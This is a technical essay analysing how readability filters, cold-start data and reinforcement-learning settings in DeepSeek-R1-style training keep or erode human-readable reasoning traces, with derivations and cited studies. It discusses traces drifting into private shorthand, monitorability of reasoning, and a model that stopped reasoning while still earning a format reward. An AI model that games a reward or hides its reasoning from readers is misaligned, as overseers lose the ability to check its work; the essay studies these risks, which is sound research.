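A filter makes two kinds of mistake: it passes some unreadable traces and discards some readable ones. Let q be the share of correct traces that are unreadable, f the probability that the filter passes an unreadable trace, and t the probability that it passes a readable one. The unreadable share of what remains is

qf / (qf + (1 − q)t)

If 200 of 1,000 correct traces are unreadable, then q = 0.20. With f = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the filter passes 20 of the 200 unreadable traces and 720 of the 800 readable ones. The unreadable share falls from 20% to 20/740, or about 2.7%. The filter also discards 80 readable traces, almost a third of the 260 it removes.

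The filter multiplies the odds that a trace is unreadable by f/t. Here they fall from one unreadable trace for every 4 readable ones to one for every 36. A stricter filter that halves both f and t leaves f/t unchanged, so it discards half of the surviving data without changing the unreadable share.

DeepSeek-AI has not published q, f or t. If these invented values held for R1, about 16,000 of the 600,000 reasoning examples would still be unreadable, probably more examples than the whole cold-start dataset contained. The result depends heavily on f, as the table shows for q = 0.20 and t = 0.9.

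| Chance that an unreadable trace passes (f) | Share of correct traces kept | Unreadable share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 12.2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 20.0% |
| 1.0 | 92% | 21.7% |

When f equals t, the filter discards data at random and does not improve it, as happens with any defect the rules do not test for. When f is higher than t, filtering makes the data worse.

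### Losing the hard problems

Filtering for readability also changes which problems the data covers. Suppose the checkpoint solves a hard problem 5% of the time and DeepSeek-AI draws 16 samples. The chance of at least one correct sample is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. If only 40% of the correct samples are readable, each sample has a 2% chance of being both correct and readable, and the chance of at least one such sample is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The data therefore loses about half of the hard problems it would otherwise have included. Getting back to 56% would take 41 samples per problem.

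The 40% is an assumption, but readability could well be lower on hard problems because their traces are longer. If each thousand tokens had a 5% chance of containing a language switch, about 90% of 2,000-token traces would be free of switches, compared with only about 40% of 18,000-token traces.

Easy problems dominate the filtered data. A problem that the model solves 80% of the time, with 90% of its correct traces readable, yields on average about 11.5 usable traces from 16 samples, while the hard problem yields a third of a trace. Singh and colleagues, who did not filter for readability, had a milder imbalance and kept at most 10 solutions per problem. A cap reduces the surplus of easy examples but does not help a problem with no usable samples. Drawing more samples does help, but *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025)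 points out that it takes many samples to find one acceptable trace when a model's probability is concentrated on wrong reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. On a set of common-sense questions, this raised the share of training questions with a usable trace from about 70% to 87%. But in preliminary experiments by Singh and colleagues, hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. Hints are also a strange way to collect readable reasoning, since the trace justifies an answer the model already had.

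### What the rules miss, and whether a model judge would do better

R1's three formatting rules, like the language checks described earlier, would accept fluent English even if its words had shifted in meaning or it skipped steps. Private shorthand might pass more easily than careful prose because its paragraphs are short. If so, f would exceed t, and the filter would slightly raise the share of shorthand in the data.

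The correctness check catches some of these traces, but only when the defect leads to a wrong answer. When Zelikman and colleagues' model used a different number of calculations from the reference solution on grade-school problems, it usually used fewer, sometimes because it had skipped steps. On five-way multiple-choice questions, a random guess passes the check about a fifth of the time, and some of the accepted reasoning merely asserted that the chosen answer had the property the question asked about. The researchers also tried sampling at higher temperatures to collect more correct answers. On arithmetic, the model then learned to write working that degenerated into nonsense, even though every training example had ended in the right answer.

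A language model could read each trace instead. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, uses three commercial models to estimate what percentage of a response is illegible or irrelevant, regardless of whether the answer is right. It averages the three estimates to reduce the bias of any one model. The paper uses this score to compare training methods, but a developer could also use it as a filter by rejecting traces that score above a set limit. Such a filter should catch corrupted text and meaningless phrases that contain only ordinary English words, which a language rule cannot detect.

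Skipped steps are harder for a judge to detect. Roytburg and colleagues warn that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still omit reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. A weaker judge might therefore make a better filter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell which steps matter. They measured a step's importance by how much including it changed the model's chance of a correct answer, which they estimated by having the model finish the problem many times. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in these estimates. If judges often misjudge the importance of steps they can read, they will probably also struggle to notice when an important one is missing.

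A judge that reads one trace at a time might miss private shorthand. It might accept a slightly odd word, because only a comparison across thousands of traces would show that the word had taken on a consistent new meaning.

Rules take almost no compute to run. A judge model would have to process all of R1's reasoning examples, about 4 billion tokens, plus everything it rejected. That is a lot of text but hardly prohibitive, since DeepSeek-AI already used V3 to grade some of the answers. A judge is also harder to inspect than a rule about long paragraphs, because nobody can list in advance what it will reject.

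### Why filtering acts as a reward

Fine-tuning a model on its own accepted samples begins with the same change to its weights that reinforcement learning would make. Let y stand for a whole response, trace and answer together, and π(y) for the probability that the model writes it. Define a reward r(y) that is 1 if the response is correct and passes the readability filter, and 0 otherwise. The model's expected reward is

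J = Σ π(y) r(y)

summed over all possible responses. A policy-gradient step changes the weights in the direction that increases J fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇J. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over responses that the model itself writes, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. With N samples, of which K are accepted, the rejected ones contribute zero and the estimate is

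(1/N) × the sum of ∇log π(y) over the K accepted samples

Fine-tuning on the accepted samples maximises their average log-probability, and the gradient of that is

(1/K) × the same sum

When K of a model's N responses pass the filter, the policy-gradient step points the same way as the step from fine-tuning on the passing responses, but is K/N times as long at the same learning rate. If 6 of 16 responses pass, the policy-gradient step is 6/16 as long. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any yes-or-no test, and Zelikman and colleagues had described STaR as an approximate policy gradient in 2022. A cap on examples per question makes the match inexact because it reduces the weight of easy questions.

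Fine-tuning on accepted samples matches reinforcement learning exactly only for the first step. After that, the model's weights have changed, but the samples still come from the old weights. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples, and *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that with a yes-or-no reward it amounts to alternating between rejection sampling and fitting the model to the accepted samples. Ordinary fine-tuning makes many passes over one fixed set. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) explains that this fits the model to the sampling model's own distribution with the rejected responses removed. If 30% of the sampling model's responses are acceptable algebra, 10% are acceptable geometry and the rest fail, a perfect fit would produce 75% algebra and 25% geometry. This fine-tuning can change how often the model writes well, but its examples include only responses that the sampling model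 could already produce.

GRPO also lowers the probability of failed answers, while rejection sampling simply discards them. This difference seems to have only a modest effect in practice. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with both methods, drawing new samples throughout. Average accuracy rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with plain rejection sampling and to 56.3% with GRPO. Rejection sampling with a correction for slightly outdated samples reached 56.1%. This corrected version improved faster than GRPO at first, then fell behind as the model's output became less varied. A readability filter might speed up that loss of variety, because it removes whole styles of writing along with the unreadable traces.

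The method depends on selecting good samples. In one experiment, Corrêa and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model plan how to restack blocks in 1,000 tasks. One round of fine-tuning on its valid plans raised the number it solved from 52 to about 110. Training on all of its plans, valid or not, raised the number only to 71.

A developer who chooses the filter's rules is therefore choosing a reward, even if they think of it as cleaning data. R1's filter rewarded short paragraphs as directly as consistent language. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such an implicit reward is hard to control and that a biased filter could pass its bias on to later models. The risk is limited in a single round because the filter can only choose among traces the checkpoint already writes, and the checkpoint has no chance to adapt to the rules.

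### When a different model learns from the samples

The derivation assumes that the model being trained wrote the samples. At R1's second supervised stage, the checkpoint wrote them and the base model learned from them. Write c(y) for the probability that the checkpoint gives a response and b(y) for the probability that the base model gives it. The first fine-tuning step now follows

Σ c(y) r(y) ∇log b(y)

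which equals

Σ b(y) × [c(y)/b(y)] r(y) × ∇log b(y)

This is still a policy-gradient step for the base model, and rejected responses still get a reward of 0. But the reward for an accepted response is now c(y)/b(y) instead of 1. This ratio is how many times more likely the checkpoint is than the base model to write the response.

The extra factor transfers reasoning ability to the base model by giving a large reward to long correct solutions, which the checkpoint is far more likely than the base model to write. It transfers style in the same way. Suppose two accepted responses differ only in one phrase. The checkpoint is 50 times as likely as the base model to write the first version, and the two models are equally likely to write the second. The first version then gets 50 times the reward of the second, whether its phrase is a useful check or private shorthand that the rules failed to catch.

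As training continues, fine-tuning also becomes a less direct way to pursue the reward. Let R be the new model's probability of writing a response divided by the checkpoint's. The new model's expected reward is the average of R × r over the checkpoint's samples. For any positive R,

R ≥ 1 + log R

so the average of (1 + log R) × r can never be higher than the expected reward. The only part of that average that training can change is the log-probability of the accepted responses, which is what fine-tuning maximises. Fine-tuning thus raises a lower bound on the reward instead of the reward itself. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes this result to Qin and Springenberg and notes that the bound gets looser as the two models move apart. When R is 1, the two sides are equal. When R is 0.01, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is about −3.6.

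A fresh base model's output distribution starts very far from the checkpoint's. If the base model gave each token of a 6,000-token response just 1% less probability than the checkpoint did, it would give the whole response about 10⁻²⁶ times the checkpoint's probability. Fine-tuning it is therefore better understood as imitating the checkpoint's accepted text than as reinforcement learning with a readability reward. Restarting from the base model removes habits that exist only in the checkpoint's weights or in rejected traces, but the new model learns any habit that passes the filter.

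## Why outcome rewards preserve or erode a readable start

DeepSeek-AI followed each of R1's supervised stages with reinforcement learning. The model entering each reinforcement learning stage wrote mostly readable traces, plus some unreadable ones that the rewriting or the filter had missed. An outcome reward does not score wording, but it still favours a way of writing if traces written that way reach the right answer more often. Whether the traces stay readable therefore depends largely on the size of that accuracy difference relative to the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

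### Two styles and one penalty

A deliberately simplified model makes the comparison exact. Suppose a language model makes one choice per question, between a readable and an unreadable style. Its accuracy is a_R in the readable style and a_U in the unreadable one, and training cannot change either figure. It starts out choosing the unreadable style with probability p₀, and training can move that probability to any value p. The average reward is

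p a_U + (1 − p) a_R

and the KL divergence, which measures the distance from the reference model, is

KL = p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

Training maximises the reward minus β × KL, where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum the derivative with respect to p is zero, so

a_U − a_R = β [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = exp((a_U − a_R)/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀)

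Training multiplies the odds of the unreadable style by exp((a_U − a_R)/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the same rule for any number of possible responses. In the best distribution, each response's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

If 1% of traces start out unreadable, the share settles at these values.

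| β | Unreadable style one point more accurate | Equally accurate | One point less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 1% | below 0.0001% |

The share jumps in the last row because the penalty has a maximum. Moving from 1% unreadable to nearly 100% produces a KL of about 4.6. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.046, far more than the 0.01 of extra reward, but at β = 0.001 it is 0.0046, less than half the extra reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and a coefficient of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. The paper also points out that when two responses earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model,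 however weak the penalty, so a weak penalty erodes readability only when unreadable reasoning is more accurate.

A more thorough cold start gives limited protection, because the final odds of unreadable reasoning are proportional to the starting odds but grow exponentially with its accuracy advantage. Even if the cold start cut the unreadable share from 1% to 0.01%, a one-point accuracy advantage at β = 0.001 would bring the share up to 69%.

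DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a right-or-wrong reward, so it at least doubles the accuracy gap relative to the KL penalty. With these numbers, if unreadable traces had been one percentage point more accurate than readable ones, training would eventually have made nearly all of R1's traces unreadable.

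### Why real runs stop short

The calculation gives the end point of training, but a real run may still be far from it when the developer stops. One reason is that a small accuracy gap is hard to detect from samples. Each of R1's training steps used 512 answers. If 1% of them are unreadable, that is about five per step, too few to give a useful estimate of their accuracy. Estimating an accuracy of around 50% to within one percentage point (one standard error) takes about 2,500 answers, which is the number of unreadable answers in nearly 500 steps. Until then, chance affects the style at least as much as the gap does. A ten-point gap would be detectable a hundred times sooner.

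Training also runs out of questions to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO tends to reinforce correct reasoning even though it rewards only the answer, provided that correct reasoning more often leads to correct answers. By the same argument, GRPO would favor whichever style of trace, readable or unreadable, is more accurate. But the argument requires groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When they reproduced an R1-Zero-style run on a 32-billion-parameter model, most of the training questions they tracked had accuracy close to 100% after 400 steps. Yet on the median question, a model judge found sound reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. Further training on these questions could no longer remove such flaws.

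Once the model solves a question every time, the outcome reward stops changing how it writes about that question, whether the text is readable or not. Wen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that R1-Zero's readability problems arose because training reinforced flawed reasoning that happened to reach right answers.

### What happens when the reference model moves

The two-style model keeps the reference fixed at the cold-start model, but DeepSeek-AI replaced R1's reference every 400 steps, as with R1-Zero. The penalty therefore discouraged departures from the cold-start model only during the first 400 steps. If the style had drifted by then, the penalty would afterwards have resisted a return to the original style as much as any further drift.

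DeepSeek-AI made these replacements, or reference resets, because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference would limit how far it could explore. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a similar reason. While training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's outputs, NVIDIA found that the KL term could come to dominate training and shrink the updates, so it reset the reference when progress stalled or scores fell.

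In the two-style model, suppose β = 0.01, the unreadable style has a one-point advantage, and training settles before each reset. Every round then multiplies the odds of unreadable reasoning by e, about 2.7, so its share rises from 1% to 2.7%, then 6.9%, then about 17% after three rounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the best policy after i rounds is the one that a single round would give with a penalty of β/i, so the effective penalty approaches zero as the number of resets grows.

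That equivalence holds for the end point of training, but not necessarily for the steps along the way. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed penalty. No fixed β they tried did as well as the resets. They attribute the difference to the extra training between resets, which moves the model into regions where small changes to its weights matter less. Whether this also affects style is unknown.

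Some developers now omit the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples, and note that the Kimi team kept it for stability. NVIDIA's researchers argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to base models, and that a model which already writes coherent traces still benefits from it. But they set β at 0.0001, which in the two-style model would offer almost no protection against a one-point gap. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse onto a few outcomes, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

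### One problem on its own

The two-style model exaggerates in one respect. It assumes that training can change how often the language model writes in each style but not which answers it gives within a style, so switching style is the only way to earn more reward. On a single problem, training can do better by reinforcing the correct responses in both styles and suppressing the wrong ones. The odds of the unreadable style then grow by

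(a_U e^(1/β) + 1 − a_U) / (a_R e^(1/β) + 1 − a_R)

which is always less than a_U/a_R if the unreadable style is more accurate. With accuracies of 51% and 50%, the factor is at most 1.02, and an unreadable share of 1% becomes 1.02%. Resets cannot raise it any further, because once the wrong answers are gone there is no difference left to exploit. The factor can be large on hard problems, though. If readable traces succeed 2% of the time and unreadable ones 10%, the odds can grow fivefold and the share can reach almost 5%.

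*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks, the best distribution approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A readable start would survive this almost intact. But a language model usually cannot reproduce this distribution exactly, because changing the probability of one response changes others. Among the distributions the model can produce, a small β favours accuracy over closeness to this one. In Dymetman's toy example, a distribution that is right 98% of the time but heavily distorted beats one that is right 93% of the time and nearly undistorted.

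This is likely to harm style, because a habit learned on one problem carries over to others. If it carried over completely, and each new problem multiplied the odds of unreadable reasoning by 1.02, the unreadable share would rise from 1% to about 7% after 100 problems and to 50% after about 230. R1's reinforcement-learning data contained about 80,000 reasoning questions. In practice, the factor would shrink towards 1 as accuracy improved in both styles, so real training should fall between the single problem and the two-style model.

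### When a language reward outweighs an accuracy gap

Adding a language-consistency reward changes the quantity in the exponent. If w is the weight on this reward, the readable style gains ground whenever

w × (readable trace's share of target-language words − unreadable trace's share) > a_U − a_R

DeepSeek-AI added the language-consistency reward directly, with a weight w of 1. A trace with a tenth of its words in the wrong language scores 0.1 less than a consistent one, which outweighs any accuracy advantage of less than ten percentage points. If the advantage is one point and β is 0.01, the share of unreadable traces falls from 1% to about 0.0001%, whereas without the reward it would rise to 2.7%. In DeepSeek-AI's own test on a smaller model, language consistency held steady with this reward and declined without it.

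For a small lapse, such as two foreign words in 400, the difference in reward is only 0.005, which is less than a one-point accuracy advantage. At β = 0.001, the unreadable share would still climb to 60%. The reward also doesn't discourage text that is hard to read for reasons other than its language.

GRPO's normalization makes the language reward strongest on questions the model has already mastered. Suppose all sixteen answers to a question are correct and one of them mixes languages, scoring 0.9. Without the language reward, every advantage would be zero. With it, the standard deviation is only 0.024, so the mixed trace gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get +0.26 each. If only four of the sixteen answers were right, the same mixing would change a trace's advantage by only about 0.2. The language reward can therefore keep reducing language mixing on solved questions after the accuracy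 reward has stopped providing a training signal there. This benefit depends on the training recipe. NVIDIA's researchers discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which would have removed these all-correct groups.

A reward that is easy to earn can also keep a model from improving on a harder one. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with one reward for format and another for correctness. With no penalty or other regularization, the model optimized mainly for format and reached 52.1% accuracy. With their method, which discourages sharp changes in reward, it followed the format slightly less well but reached 56.2%. Writing in one language is also easier than solving a problem, so a heavily weighted language reward could reduce accuracy in a similar way.

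### Does reinforcement learning behave this way?

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the two-style model. It trained small language models from scratch on mathematics data that included solutions in three recognisable formats, two based on code and one in ordinary prose. It then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and tracked how often each format appeared. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, a 150-million-parameter model had almost stopped using two of the formats within one pass through the questions. With a coefficient of 0.01, the model still used the remaining one most often but kept writing some solutions in prose, and its final accuracy was about the same.

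Both results fit the two-style model. The winning format was also usually the most accurate one, as the model predicts. In one case it started out in only 28% of solutions, against 62% for its rival, and still took over. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the rival's data in pre-training, the rival won, even though it was less accurate at the start and overall accuracy dropped. The two-style model cannot produce that outcome. Real training updates shared weights from noisy samples, so a format that had more pre-training data may improve faster or gain an early lead that it then keeps.

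The format also depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture as the first 150-million-parameter model moved to prose instead of code. This is mildly encouraging for readability, since the larger model did better in the format that people find easier to follow. But two sizes of very small model are weak evidence of a trend, and both formats were already in the data, which included no private shorthand that the models could have chosen instead.

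Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less than a very weak KL penalty would allow. *RL's Razor* finds that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to the original model in KL divergence, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this difference to the training data rather than the KL penalty. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own current responses, so each update starts from what it already does. Fine-tuning on samples from the initial model did not achieve the same benefit, but fine-tuning on samples refreshed every epoch achieved much of it.

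These studies are about keeping old abilities, and neither measured readability. If their findings extend to style, a model that can solve its problems in readable English is unlikely to drift away from it, even with no penalty. This is less likely to hold if an unreadable style is more accurate, because the solution closest to the starting model may then use that style. Many small updates over a long training run can also move a model far from where it started.

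Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted how many different ways a model reasons about a problem. They drew 256 answers per problem and grouped them by character overlap, so the count reflects wording as well as method. Their fine-tuned models were all trained on R1's outputs. These are the average counts for 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2025 and for 7-billion-parameter models on a set of programming problems.

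| Training | AIME 2025: correct | AIME 2025: incorrect | Programming: correct | Programming: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 97.1 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 2.3 | 41.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 14.4 | 67.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.0 | 16.5 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

Fine-tuning added correct paths, and reinforcement learning then removed about half of them and, in mathematics, most of the incorrect ones. On AIME 2024, however, the number of correct paths barely changed, from 22.2 before reinforcement learning to 22.5 after. Matsutani and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning concentrated the reasoning in fewer recurring steps, while fine-tuning spread it over more.

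A cold start matters partly because it supplies the reasoning paths from which reinforcement learning selects. If almost all of the correct paths it adds are readable, reinforcement learning can discard half of them without harming readability. But a few unreadable paths are likely to remain if they are among the most reliable.

### Drift between equally good styles

The two-style model predicts no change when both styles are equally accurate, but real training uses finite samples, so the share of unreadable traces can drift by chance. If each round trains the language model on a batch of its own correct answers, as rejection sampling does, some batches will contain slightly more unreadable traces than the model's average, and the next round will start from that higher share. Gains and losses balance on average, so the expected share stays at 1%. But once the share reaches 0% or 100% it stays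 there, so after enough rounds about 1% of runs would end up entirely unreadable and the rest entirely readable.

This kind of drift favours whatever is common at the start, which helps a developer with a clean cold start. But a trace contains many small habits of wording. If a thousand of them began at 1% each and drifted independently, about ten would take over, and the text could turn odd in places while staying readable overall. Dymetman explains that a pure outcome reward would not reverse these changes because it gives the same score to every mixture of correct answers, including one that always produces the same answer.

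Zhao and colleagues saw something like this on a small scale. One of their models at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the descriptions in its code, then settled on one, though the choice doesn't affect whether the code works. Drift need not be purely random, since Matsutani and colleagues cite a finding that biased updates can sharpen a model's preferences even when the rewards are random.

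Raising the sampling temperature lets more unusual text into the process. Going from a temperature of 1 to T turns a small probability q into roughly q^(1/T). If an odd token has a 1 in 100,000 chance at each position, about 6% of 6,000-token traces will contain it at a temperature of 1. About 34% will at 1.2, which NVIDIA's researchers used to encourage exploration, and only about 0.04% will at 0.7. DeepSeek-AI lowered the temperature to 0.7 for R1's final round of reinforcement learning because higher values made the text incoherent. The earlier experiments with small models fit the same pattern, producing junk at 1.5.

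Length limits can create an accuracy gap where none existed. Suppose readable and unreadable traces would both be right 80% of the time, but readable ones are longer and 5% of them hit the limit before giving an answer. Accuracy for readable traces then falls to 76%. At β = 0.01, that four-point gap raises the share of unreadable traces from 1% to about 36%. NVIDIA's researchers limited responses to about 8,000 tokens for most of their training, and the model's responses first got shorter and then grew again as it improved. Later, the responses suddenly lengthened because the model was repeating itself and failing to stop, and the researchers added a penalty for responses that did not end properly.

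R1's first round of reinforcement learning had a looser limit of 32,768 tokens, over five times the average length of the mathematics examples later collected from that checkpoint. The KL penalty did not encourage brevity either, since GRPO applies it separately from the reward. PPO, an older algorithm, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, which DeepSeek-AI says may discourage long responses. But the same token limit seems to have constrained R1-Zero, whose accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit after 8,200 steps. If the limit constrained R1 too, it probably did so on the hardest problems, where traces run longest.

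## What happened to readability under further training

To test how long readability lasts under further training, DeepSeek-AI used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on readable traces. It trained the model with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with the language-consistency reward and once without. The share of words in the target language fell gradually without the reward but held steady with it. The two versions did about equally well on mathematics, and the one trained with the reward did slightly worse on programming problems.

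Language consistency declined slowly, probably by less than 3 percentage points per thousand steps on average, given that the chart in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* runs from 0.86 to 1.00. An average of 0.9 could mean that every trace has a tenth of its words in the wrong language, or that one trace in ten is entirely in the wrong language. The chart doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the first would affect every reader and the second only a few.

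This is the most direct test of whether curated data has a lasting effect, because the model started from readable text and only the reward differed between the runs. DeepSeek-AI describes the curated data in one place as R1's cold-start data and in another as the full set of 800,000 examples. If the second description is right, even a dataset far larger than R1's cold start did not keep the language consistent.

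The test covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one narrow measure, the share of words in the target language. The traces may have changed in ways this measure does not capture. In the run with the language reward, training rewarded a higher share, so the steady score shows little more than that the reward worked.

To keep R1 readable, DeepSeek-AI retained the language-consistency reward and lowered the temperature in the final round of reinforcement learning. The released model's readability therefore reflects both the curated data and these later measures.

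### When the language changes suddenly

Drift can be much faster than in DeepSeek-AI's test. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) used GRPO to train small models on translations of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into five languages. The models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, but not on curated reasoning traces. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, first reasoned in Ukrainian when the questions were in Ukrainian. Between about steps 100 and 250, it switched to English, and its accuracy jumped at the same time.

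The switch did not happen in every case. The table gives results on GSM8K questions in the target language, before and after training, for six of the fifteen combinations of model and language.

| Model and language | Target-language words, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 82.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Korean | 90.5% | 82.4% | 46.8% | 61.3% |
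| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 97.0% | 96.4% | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 87.2% | 8.3% | 36.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 98.8% | 99.3% | 34.8% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Chinese | 75.8% | 0.3% | 25.5% | 59.8% |

In these examples, the models that switched to English gained the most accuracy. According to the researchers, training reinforced English reasoning because it succeeded more often, which matches the previous section's account of how an accuracy gap drives a change of style. Harder problems seem to widen the gap. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, the figure dropped to 14.5%.

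*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also tested ways to prevent the switch. A language-consistency reward kept the Llama model reasoning mostly in Ukrainian, with a smaller gain in accuracy. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 also kept the reasoning mostly in Ukrainian, with 81% of the words in that language. Exploration therefore seems to matter even when the text contains no junk, because a model has to produce English reasoning by chance before training can reinforce it.

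This may help explain why the drift in DeepSeek-AI's test was so mild. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could reason roughly equally well in the languages it mixed, switching between them would have improved its accuracy very little.

### With and without a cold start

While the DeepSeek-AI test compared two rewards from the same readable start, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, compared training with and without a cold start. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. The reward depended mostly on the prediction and slightly on the format.

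Without a cold start, the model's reasoning became incoherent partway through training, and then the model stopped reasoning. It still earned the format reward by writing the required markers. After the researchers penalized responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction.

Mule and colleagues then took 170 explanations from research papers, set some aside for validation, and fine-tuned the model on the rest as a small cold-start set before reinforcement learning. With the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as before, a GRPO variant called DAPO, the model now wrote coherent reasoning to the end of training. A larger cold-start set made with GPT-5 had the same effect. But when they used a different variant, Dr. GRPO, after the small cold start, the reasoning got shorter during training. The model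 often justified its choice superficially, for example by saying that one idea was more recent even when neither description contained a date.

The model that had stopped reasoning was about as accurate as the others, scoring 72.7% against 71.4% for both models that had started from the small set. (The researchers counted a prediction as right only if the model chose the better idea in both orderings of the pair, so random guessing would score 25%.) The reward on this task did not favor keeping the reasoning, yet under DAPO the cold start was enough to preserve it. That is encouraging, but the same start had a different outcome under Dr. GRPO, which is only modestly different. The researchers judged coherence by reading the traces and did not score it, so they could have missed a gradual decline.

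Other studies have found that related qualities can improve during reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on mathematics, code, science and instruction following. It describes earlier findings that monitorability often rises early in training, even though it is not rewarded, and reports that the size of the gain depends strongly on the training data. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning made the reasoning more useful to an outside checker and gave it more influence on the answer. Both qualities then kept improving during reinforcement learning. These qualities differ from readability, but the results count against the idea that further training must undo a good start.

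### New skills and new wording

Whether a model's language drifts may depend on how much the model has to learn. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proposes that a model tends to develop strange wording while discovering new ways to solve problems. If it can already solve them, reinforcement learning mostly makes its existing habits more reliable, so its language is unlikely to change much.

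The researchers ran their experiment on GSM8K with three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, training each five times with reinforcement learning and five times by fine-tuning on worked solutions. They then showed small chat models the opening part of each trace, without the question, and had them guess the trace's final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were worse when the trace came from reinforcement learning than when it came from fine-tuning, even among checkpoints of similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

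Before training, Qwen's first answer was right for about 61% of the problems, but it then kept going and invented more questions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 79%, and much of the apparent progress came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma started at about 8% and 3%, so they had far more to learn. Separate reinforcement learning runs of these two models were also worse at predicting one another's answers than their fine-tuned counterparts were, which suggests that each run had changed in a different way.

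If this explanation is right, the effect of a cold start should last longer when it teaches a model to solve its training problems in readable language than when it changes only the style. The experiment doesn't test that, because no model went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It compares reinforcement learning with imitation of human-written solutions, not with the model's own earlier traces, so part of the gap may come from how predictable the human solutions are. In the paper's main example, the trained model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The researchers interpret this as a shift in what the words refer to, but an ordinary mistake by a very small model would look much the same.

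### Heat, divergence and length

The SPAR experiments also started from readable models, since both had been trained on R1's outputs. Nonsense appeared mainly at a temperature of 1.5. The researchers trained small add-on sets of weights instead of the full models, which may have limited how much their language could change.

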